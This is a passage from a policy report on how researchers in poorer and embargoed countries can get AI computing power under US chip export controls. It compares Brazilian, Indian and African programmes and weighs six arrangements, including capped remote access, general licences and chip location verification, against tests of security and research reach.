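*India Expands Supercomputing to Boost AI, Weather, and Scientific Research* (Mehta, 2026) reports that India's separate National Supercomputing Mission has deployed 40 supercomputers for weather forecasting and other science as well as AI.

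### Brazil's working computer and its planned one

Brazil's Santos Dumont supercomputer serves more than 2,500 users on over 400 research projects, according to the annual report (*Relatorio Anual TCG 2025*) of LNCC, the national scientific computing laboratory that runs it. A 2025 upgrade raised its speed to 24 petaflops, about the same as 350 H100s at the 64-bit precision that scientists use for simulations. If the machine ran all year and the projects shared it equally, each would get roughly 7,700 H100-hours.

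Individual awards can be much smaller. The Federal University of Recôncavo da Bahia (UFRB) has a quota of four projects, each with up to five users and 100,000 core-hours over 12 months, according to UFRB's *Edital 06/2026* (2026). A core-hour is one processor core running for one hour. Assuming 12 cores per V100, as on the machine's older GPU nodes, an award provides about 8,300 V100-hours, equivalent to about 1,050 H100-hours, or four H100s for 11 days. Applicants must be full-time staff with at least a master's degree, and a panel scores the proposal's scientific merit, feasibility and need for a supercomputer. The university closed applications on 12 July and planned to register the winners with LNCC on 10 August.

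Brazil's national research network, RNP, is also starting a shared GPU service, but its *Mais GPUs mais ciencia* (2026) describes only two groups of eight GPUs. Running continuously for a year, they would supply about 140,000 GPU-hours. RNP plans to divide individual GPUs into up to seven parts, which suits students testing code.

The government's plans are far larger. In August 2026 it announced a 7,200-petaflop supercomputer for businesses, universities and public bodies, due to start running in late 2027, according to Lusa's *Brazil* (2026). That speed equals about 3,600 H100s if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic or 7,300 if it refers to 16-bit, so running the machine for a full year would provide 32 to 64 million GPU-hours.

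So far the project has delivered nothing. Queiroz (2026) reports in *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027* that the foundation running the tender suspended it on 29 October. The tender documents contain conflicting terms for the supplier's guarantee and delivery times. Once the foundation republishes them, bidders get 35 working days, and the winner may take up to 520 days to deliver. Queiroz therefore expects the machine in 2028 or even 2029. The first payment is due when the contract is signed, so no supplier has been paid.

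The government also announced about 1.3 billion reais for a computing project in Rio de Janeiro with the Chinese companies Huawei and iFlytek, mainly to develop language models. China Economic Review's *Brazil splits new supercomputer project between US, China* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that officials expect Nvidia to win the separate tender. If Huawei supplies AI chips in quantity, the Rio project could become its first large deployment abroad.

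### African projects and United Nations funds

Cassava Technologies, an African telecoms and data-centre company, announced in 2025 that it would install 3,000 Nvidia GPUs in South Africa, followed by 12,000 more in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. It sells time on these sites, which it calls "AI factories". The first 3,000 GPUs could supply about 26 million GPU-hours a year. Reserving even 1% of that for academics would give them about 260,000 GPU-hours, enough for seven groups to use four GPUs each all year.

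In the same year, Italy and the UN Development Programme opened an AI hub in Rome, partly to help African developers find computing power. The UN Secretary-General proposed a global fund for AI capacity in poorer countries, with a target of $1–3 billion. The three announcements cover chips and money, but published counts of the GPU-hours that African academics have received from them are hard to find, so none can be included in a total.

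### Allied computers and company credits

Japan's ABCI 3.0 has 6,128 H200 GPUs, which could supply 54 million GPU-hours a year. Prabhakar and colleagues caution that a machine's size or ranking does not show whether outside researchers can use it. Access usually depends on having a local partner. Applications to use the European Union's shared supercomputers, for example, generally need a lead applicant based in a member or associated country, so a Kenyan group would have to join a European team.

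The US Department of Energy's INCITE programme has long accepted proposals from researchers based abroad. Its awards run to hundreds of thousands of node-hours. Each node of the Frontier supercomputer has four GPUs, so one award can exceed a million GPU-hours. But INCITE chooses projects that need a large part of a machine at once, which rules out most university laboratories, including American ones.

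Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia give academics credits or free computing time, usually after reading a short proposal. At $2 to $4 an hour for an H100, a $5,000 credit buys 1,250 to 2,500 GPU-hours. That is enough to fine-tune a small model, and researchers can use the credit without running a tender or having hardware shipped. The companies screen recipients against sanctions lists and rarely publish a breakdown of awards by country.

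| Award | GPU-hours | How long it would run four GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| India, largest automatic approval | Just under 5,000 | 52 days |
| India, average approved project | 39,000 | 13 months |
| UFRB project on Santos Dumont | About 1,050 (H100 equivalent) | 11 days |
| Cloud credit of $5,000 | 1,250–2,500 (H100) | 13–26 days |
| INCITE award on Frontier | Over 1 million | Decades |

India's approved hours and a full year of Santos Dumont total about 12 million GPU-hours, slightly more than the 10 million in the estimate for African data scientists. But those hours go to people in India and Brazil, and nearly all of Santos Dumont's time is already taken. A data scientist in Ghana or Vietnam can use neither scheme and has to rely on company credits, a foreign partner or rented chips.

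### Does the US AI Exports Program reach universities?

The American AI Exports Program offers government backing to companies that sell complete packages of American technology abroad, including chips, data storage, models, security and applications. The Commerce Department gave groups of US companies 90 days from 1 April 2026 to submit proposals, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce chooses among the proposals after consulting the State and Energy departments.

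Only sellers can apply to the programme, so a university in Jakarta cannot apply for itself. Its best chance would be to share a package that its government bought. Some groups of companies may form for a single deal and supply only the parts it needs, and these could in principle serve a national research centre, but a department that wants eight GPUs is too small to interest them. Fudan University's account mentions no quota or discount for research, and it is hard to find an example of a package reaching a university.

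The bundle also suits researchers poorly because a complete American package would leave less room for developers like those Munga describes, who mix American and Chinese models. The programme does not remove licence requirements, including those for chips sent to Brazil or Vietnam. A draft BIS rule that eased requirements for orders of fewer than 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips might have helped universities more, but the government withdrew it in March 2026.

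### What would a refused licence do?

| Programme | US licence for its chips | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI | Not needed at present | If Washington began to require one, installed GPUs would keep running but new rounds would stall |
| Santos Dumont | Needed for the next upgrade that uses controlled chips | The machine would age without replacement |
| Brazil's planned AI supercomputer | Needed since November 2026 | The American bid would fail |
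| Huawei and iFlytek project in Rio | No American seller to apply for one | Little direct effect |
| Cassava | Needed in Egypt, not in South Africa, Kenya, Morocco or Nigeria | The Egyptian site would stall |
| Credits for chips in the United States | Not needed | None |

Brazil's planned supercomputer is the most exposed to the controls. According to The Brazilian Report's *Brazil's AI supercomputer tender, decoded* (2026), the government wants to avoid depending on any single supplier, but powerful chips from both Nvidia and AMD require a licence. The revised tender gives 20% of the marks for domestic production, which will not help if Brazilian-assembled servers still contain foreign chips. Without a licence, Brazil would probably have to buy Chinese chips or rent American ones. The tender already allows some renting, since the supplier must provide at least 5% of the promised capacity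 within 180 days and may do so from a data centre elsewhere. That 5% would equal 180 to 365 H100s, more than most Brazilian laboratories have ever had.

American officials would also want to know who will log in. In May 2025 Brazil proposed connecting researchers from the BRICS countries, which include China, Russia and Iran, to its Santos Dumont supercomputer, whose chips together are probably below the remote-access limit. The planned supercomputer would have 58 to 115 million TPP, so users from embargoed countries would reach the limit by using between a tenth and a fifth of the machine.

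India is safer for now, though it depends heavily on imports. A statement on the government's Digital India site acknowledges that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country". The Takshashila Institution reported a plan to add 25,000 GPUs, mostly Nvidia B200s. Together they would have the total processing performance of about 57,000 H100s, which is more than the AI Diffusion Rule's cap for a whole country. That rule no longer applies, but BIS could add India to the licence requirement as suddenly as it added Brazil, and C4ADS has traced diverted chips through India. Selling spare GPUs abroad could also draw attention, because the November rule would cover an Indian supplier with large Chinese customers.

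## Which arrangements could serve both security and research?

The US government can cut off a national computing programme by adding its country to a list, because the chip rules have no separate provision for research. Six arrangements could add one. BIS has already tried versions of three of them, though mostly for companies, and Congress is debating a fourth.

### Five tests

Containment, the security test, is whether an arrangement keeps large-scale compute away from the parties the rules target, mainly Chinese AI companies and foreign military and intelligence services. A rough measure is how many dishonest institutions it would take to gather 100,000 H100s, or about 1.6 billion TPP. Reach is whether researchers could use the arrangement in all three country groups: embargoed countries, countries where sellers need a licence, and unrestricted countries with little compute. Burden is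 how much waiting, paperwork and exposure of personal data it imposes on researchers. Enforcement is whether officials could detect abuse and stop it.

The last test, uptake, is whether dealers and cloud companies would use the arrangement or keep refusing any customer whose case isn't straightforward. Even an arrangement that permits a lot can fail this test. For example, many companies withhold communication services for Iran that General License D-2 permits.

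### A small-order exemption for each institution

The AI Diffusion Rule would have let dealers ship small orders without a licence. Sastry and colleagues' advice to leave small-scale computing alone supports this exemption. BIS said such volumes did not pose "significant national security risks", according to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily.

The old limit of 26.9 million TPP was far more than a laboratory needs. A limit of 500,000 TPP would cover one server with eight B300s, or three servers with eight H100s each. To collect 100,000 H100s in a year, a smuggler would then need about 3,200 cooperating institutions, compared with 59 under the old limit.

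To stop smugglers from inventing universities, BIS could accept only those on the registers of recognised universities that most governments publish, though non-profit laboratories would need some other proof. Registers do not stop a real university from reselling its server, and a server is hard to recover once it has left the campus. BIS would therefore have to check machines after delivery, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as "extremely constrained".

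The exemption's wording would determine how many researchers it reached. The old exception left out every embargoed country. BIS could instead exclude only the eight places whose remote users it asked about in January 2026, which would make researchers in Kinshasa and Port-au-Prince eligible. The exemption would also have to cover re-exports, because a university in Africa may well buy from a dealer in Dubai. When BIS relaxed its policy on China in January, it kept the presumption of denial for re-exports, according to the rule's text in the Federal Register (2026).

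### Remote access with a cap

Egan and Heim argued that renting out compute allows finer control than selling chips. The researcher remotely uses chips in Frankfurt or Tokyo, for example, and cannot resell them, while the provider records the hours of use.

The November 2026 rule already permits this below 12 million TPP, but all of a data centre's embargoed-country customers may have to share that limit. BIS could solve the sharing problem by giving each academic institution its own allowance outside the shared total.

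An allowance of 100,000 H100-hours a year would keep 11 chips running continuously and, at 30% of peak speed, provide about 10^23 FLOP. Nearly thirty institutions would have to pool their full allowances to reach the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that Malagon and colleagues assumed for a national model. They would also need all their chips in one fast network, which the provider would have to set up and would almost certainly notice.

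Running a finished model is easier to split among institutions than training one. An intelligence service with thirty front institutions could run a hacking model on about 340 H100s, and the provider might never find out because it does not see what its customers compute. BIS's present limit already allows the equivalent of about 760 H100s, so the new allowance would add to an existing exposure.

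Some researchers could not use the arrangement because their hospital records are not allowed to leave the country. Others would worry about depending on a service that the US government can switch off, as it did with Claude Fable 5 in June.

A bigger problem is that cloud providers may be unwilling to serve these researchers. Nvidia warned its customers that the new rule could expose them to lawsuits for serving Chinese clients (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). By early December, the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to the news site AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). These were presumably large contracts, so they don't show that providers have turned away small laboratories. But they do show that cloud companies react quickly to legal risk, and the companies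 have little reason to take that risk for a small academic account.

### Vetting the institution once

BIS's validated end-user programme, which it extended to data centres in October 2024, is a model for one-time vetting. The agency reviews an operator thoroughly and may ask about its customers, security safeguards and compliance procedures, Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported. The host government must also assure the US government that the technology will be safe in its country. Under the Diffusion Rule's version, an approved operator no longer had to apply for each licence and received its own chip allocation, according to BIS guidance.

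BIS built the programme for commercial data centres. Under a research version, BIS would approve a university, or a national network acting for many universities, and make it responsible for its own users. If vetting took 200 hours of staff time and covered 500 researchers, that would be 24 minutes per researcher, compared with three hours each in the earlier example of separate ownership checks.

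The main objection to vetting is that it favours institutions that already have a compliance office. A four-person non-profit in Phnom Penh would struggle with the forms, and the requirement for a government assurance could rule out applicants in Sudan or Haiti. A regional research body could handle the forms for its small members. It could not obtain an acceptable assurance from Sudan's government, so BIS would have to replace that requirement with conditions on the institution itself, such as inspections.

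One-time vetting also moves personal records from the cloud company to the university. Most researchers would probably prefer that, but a Sudanese academic who documents abuses by an armed group might not if the state runs the university.

### A general licence with legal protection for providers

A general licence would let any provider supply up to a set amount of compute to recognised research institutions without applying for permission. The provider would follow a short published checklist: find the institution on a register, compare its name with the Entity List, and keep usage under the cap. The government could not punish a provider that had followed the checklist if a customer turned out to have lied. Nobody appears to have proposed exactly this for chips. The nearest proposal is Jafarbeklou's, that OFAC issue letters guaranteeing that technology firms will not face punishment for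 giving Iranians free scientific tools.

The protection would change the calculation that leads providers to over-comply, in which they weigh the profit from a customer against the cost of checking and the risk of a penalty. For example, a laboratory that pays $300 a month at a 20% margin earns the provider $720 a year, or $540 after a $180 check. With a fine of $300,000, the provider should refuse the laboratory if it sees more than a 1 in 556 chance of being penalised.

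A foreign cloud company risks more than a fine. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists Entity List designations among the possible penalties for evasion, and a cloud company on that list would have great difficulty buying American chips. If it valued that loss at $50 million, its break-even probability of a penalty would fall to about 1 in 93,000. Legal protection brings the actual probability close to zero for an honest provider, and a fifteen-minute checklist costs about $15, so a laboratory of this size becomes worth serving. These amounts are illustrative, but no other design lowers both the cost of checking and the risk of a penalty.

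Security officials can object that providers could complete the checklist without checking their customers carefully. Most of the Chinese institutions that C4ADS caught buying restricted chips had government and defence ties, and a provider can learn little from a university's name about who will use its account. But protection would end once a provider knew of misuse, and the cap would limit the damage before then. BIS has already exempted commercial recommender systems at any scale. A capped exemption for research would allow less computing power but require more trust, because a provider can recognise an online shop more easily than a research project.

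The licence would also be easy to revoke. OFAC gave universities 15 days to wind down when it suspended General License G in August 2026. A guaranteed notice period, or at least permission to finish projects already under way, would make the licence more useful for a two-year grant. Universities can ask for this now in public comments on the November rule.

### Location verification built into chips

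Location verification is meant to detect chips that someone has moved. The chip exchanges signed messages with a server at a known location, and the server times the replies. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of a round trip allows at most 100 kilometres of distance. A chip that replies to a server in Nairobi within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of it. A chip in Shenzhen, about 8,750 kilometres away, would need at least 87 milliseconds. Someone could delay a chip's replies to make it seem farther away, but could not make it seem nearer. Tim Fist, a former engineer quoted by TechSpot, expects the method to identify the country a chip is in.

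The Chip Security Act would require something of this kind. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced a version in the House, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text in March 2026. In mid-November the Act was still not law, but it was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). By then, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the Asia provisions in the two versions.

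*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger without legal training, quotes the committee's text at length. That text would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips, double the 180 days in the original bill. Commerce could choose signals from the chip or settle for periodic audits. Rehman argues that inspections should be random, because a smuggler who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence.

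The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately said they could do it, according to Newsroom America. Engineers have also demonstrated the timing method on H100s, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), an article for the Heritage Foundation, which supports the bill. The technical objection therefore looks weak for chips that nobody has tampered with. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises the better objection that the draft does not settle how to verify location once someone has broken into the protected part of the chip, or what happens to users who fake their signals.

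Slow networks are another difficulty, mainly for poorer countries. If traffic between Addis Ababa and a server in Nairobi went through Europe and took 150 milliseconds, the test would show only that the chip was within 15,000 kilometres of the server, a range that includes Shenzhen. Governments or chip makers could fix this by placing a timing server in each country. Power cuts would also cause false alarms, because the committee's text requires a report whenever the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, although it allows reasonable time for repairs.

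Location verification would address the objection that small orders could be resold, so BIS could offer the small-order exemption on condition that the server reports its location. Verification doesn't itself give researchers any compute, and it wouldn't stop a Chinese company from renting a chip that stays in Malaysia. Foster also plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, verified before the chip could connect. Today, a university's existing machines keep running if US policy toward its country changes, but under Foster's plan they might stop.

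### Safety-tested open models from allied developers

Open-weight models give researchers most of the benefit of a large training run, even if they lack the chips to repeat it. Gomes argues for keeping these models available, and according to Interconnects, American developers could compete with Qwen. In a stronger version of this idea, an allied developer would remove the most hazardous material from the training data, test the model for dangerous abilities, let a body such as UK AISI test it too, and then publish the weights for anyone to adapt.

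Critics object that nobody can withdraw a published model or stop users from removing its refusals. Supporters can reply that filtering the training data is harder to undo, and that a malicious user can already download a capable Chinese model, so another of similar ability adds little risk. The second argument doesn't apply to a model clearly better than every open one at, say, finding software vulnerabilities. Developers who relied on it would have to keep their open releases slightly behind the best open models in dangerous skills, even if those releases led in languages or medicine.

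Researchers in all three country groups could use such models at once, and no company would need to know who they were. That anonymity makes this the most private of the six designs and the only one in which officials could not detect or stop misuse after release. Chinese developers could build on the models too.

### A group in Addis Ababa

Suppose a university group in Addis Ababa needs 10^22 FLOP to adapt an open model to Amharic. At 30% of peak speed, the job would take about 9,300 H100-hours, or 48 days on eight chips. Renting the chips at $2 to $4 an hour would cost $18,500 to $37,000. If the group reached the 55% efficiency that Malagon and colleagues assumed, it would need about 5,000 H100-hours, costing $10,000 to $20,000.

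Training a 14-billion-parameter model takes roughly 84 billion FLOP per token, so 10^22 FLOP covers about 120 billion tokens. That is probably far more Amharic text than the group could collect, and it would leave room for repeated passes, failed runs and translated material. Without an open model to start from, the group would need 300 times as much compute, and at least $5.6 million, to match a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

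US rules have not hindered the group since Ethiopia came off the embargo list in September 2026. Even lawyers could get the country's status wrong. The law firm Perkins Coie left Ethiopia off its January 2025 list of embargoed countries, although the State Department's embargo covered it then. The designs still matter because Ethiopia could be put back on the list.

An exemption for small orders would be the slowest way for researchers to get computing power, because their university would have to run a tender, import the server and find someone to maintain it. At Malagon and colleagues' prices, a server with eight H100s costs about $343,000, the same as 15 to 29 months of continuous rental, so buying one makes sense only if many projects will share it.

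Renting could begin within days. The group would state who owns the university and pay in dollars, and the payment may be the hardest step. It would use less than a tenth of the suggested academic allowance. One-time vetting would delay this first project, probably by months, but later groups could start as quickly as the rental allowed. A general licence would add almost no paperwork for the group and would give a nervous provider a reason to accept it. Company credits of $5,000 would cover at most about a quarter of the hours, and the rest would still need funding.

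### A group in Tehran

Changing the chip rules would not be enough for a group in Tehran with the same plan for Persian, because Treasury sanctions also apply. A BIS exemption for small orders would not lift those sanctions, and the US government would be very unlikely to accept an assurance from the Iranian government as part of vetting.

Renting eight H100s from a German or Japanese company might be lawful under the chip rules, because that number is far below the limit. But the company would risk American penalties for dealing with Iran, might be subject to sanctions law at home, and would have trouble collecting payment from Iran. Getting a specific licence from OFAC would be slow and uncertain.

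A general licence could help only if the Treasury issued it alongside BIS. The simplest way would be to restore General License G, explicitly include computing services, cap the amount, and protect providers and their banks. This would reverse the August 2026 policy, so it is more a political decision than a drafting problem.

Open models are the only design that would help the group now, because it could download one and adapt it on gaming cards already in the country. Four RTX 3090s running at 30% of peak speed would take almost two years to perform 10^22 FLOP. A tenth of that would take about ten weeks and would still be useful for a small model.

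| Design | Addis Ababa: delay and paperwork | Tehran |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exemption | Months to buy and import; a certificate, if Ethiopia is listed again | Blocked by sanctions |
| Capped remote access | Days; ownership question and dollar payment | Blocked in practice |
| One-time vetting | Probably months once, then days | Blocked |
| General licence with protection | Days; provider checks a register | Works only if the Treasury joins in |
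| Location verification | None if renting; a timing server nearby if buying | No benefit |
| Open-weight models | Hours to download; no paperwork | Works now, at a smaller scale |

### Which combination does best?

| Design | Containment | Reach | Burden | Enforcement | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exemption | Good at 500,000 TPP | Licence countries, and embargoed ones if BIS includes them | Low in paperwork, high in price | Weak after delivery | Moderate |
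| Capped remote access | Good for training, weaker for running models | All three groups, except under sanctions | Low, but data leaves the country | Strong | Weak without legal protection |
| One-time vetting | Good | Poor for small non-profits and the poorest embargoed countries | High once, then low | Good if the institution is honest | Good for large universities |
| General licence with protection | Depends on the cap | Widest for computing services | Low | Moderate | Best |
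| Location verification | Good against resale, none against renting | Gives no access itself | Low, but worse on slow networks | Depends on secure chips | Compulsory, if enacted |
| Open-weight models | Poor, since anyone can use them | Everyone | None | None after release | High among users |

A general licence for capped remote access, with tested open models as the starting point, serves both goals best. The cap adds containment to the general licence, and the licence's legal protection gives providers a reason to offer remote access. Institutions that must keep data at home could use the small-order exemption with location reporting, and a national centre that needs more than the cap could go through vetting. A first version could offer only remote access, which needs no new technology and which BIS can reverse if it goes wrong.

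This combination would still leave out people without an institution, such as a freelance data scientist in Khartoum. A provider that accepted individuals under the same protection would have to verify their identities much more closely to stop a smuggler from opening a thousand accounts. Independent researchers would therefore have to give up privacy for better access.

The conflict is harder to resolve for Chinese universities. They include many of the researchers whom the controls affect, and some also do defence work. If the licence covers these universities, some of the computing power will help the Chinese military, but excluding them penalises medical and language researchers for what other departments do. A small cap reduces the security loss without removing it, so it will not satisfy officials who consider any help to a military university unacceptable.

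A fixed cap also allows institutions to train more capable models as algorithms improve. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, an allowance of 10^23 FLOP would be enough within two years to match a model that now takes 3 × 10^24. That would matter less if equally capable open models were already available. BIS could therefore review the cap each year against the best open models and cut it only when an institution could use its allowance to build a more dangerous model than anyone can already download for free.
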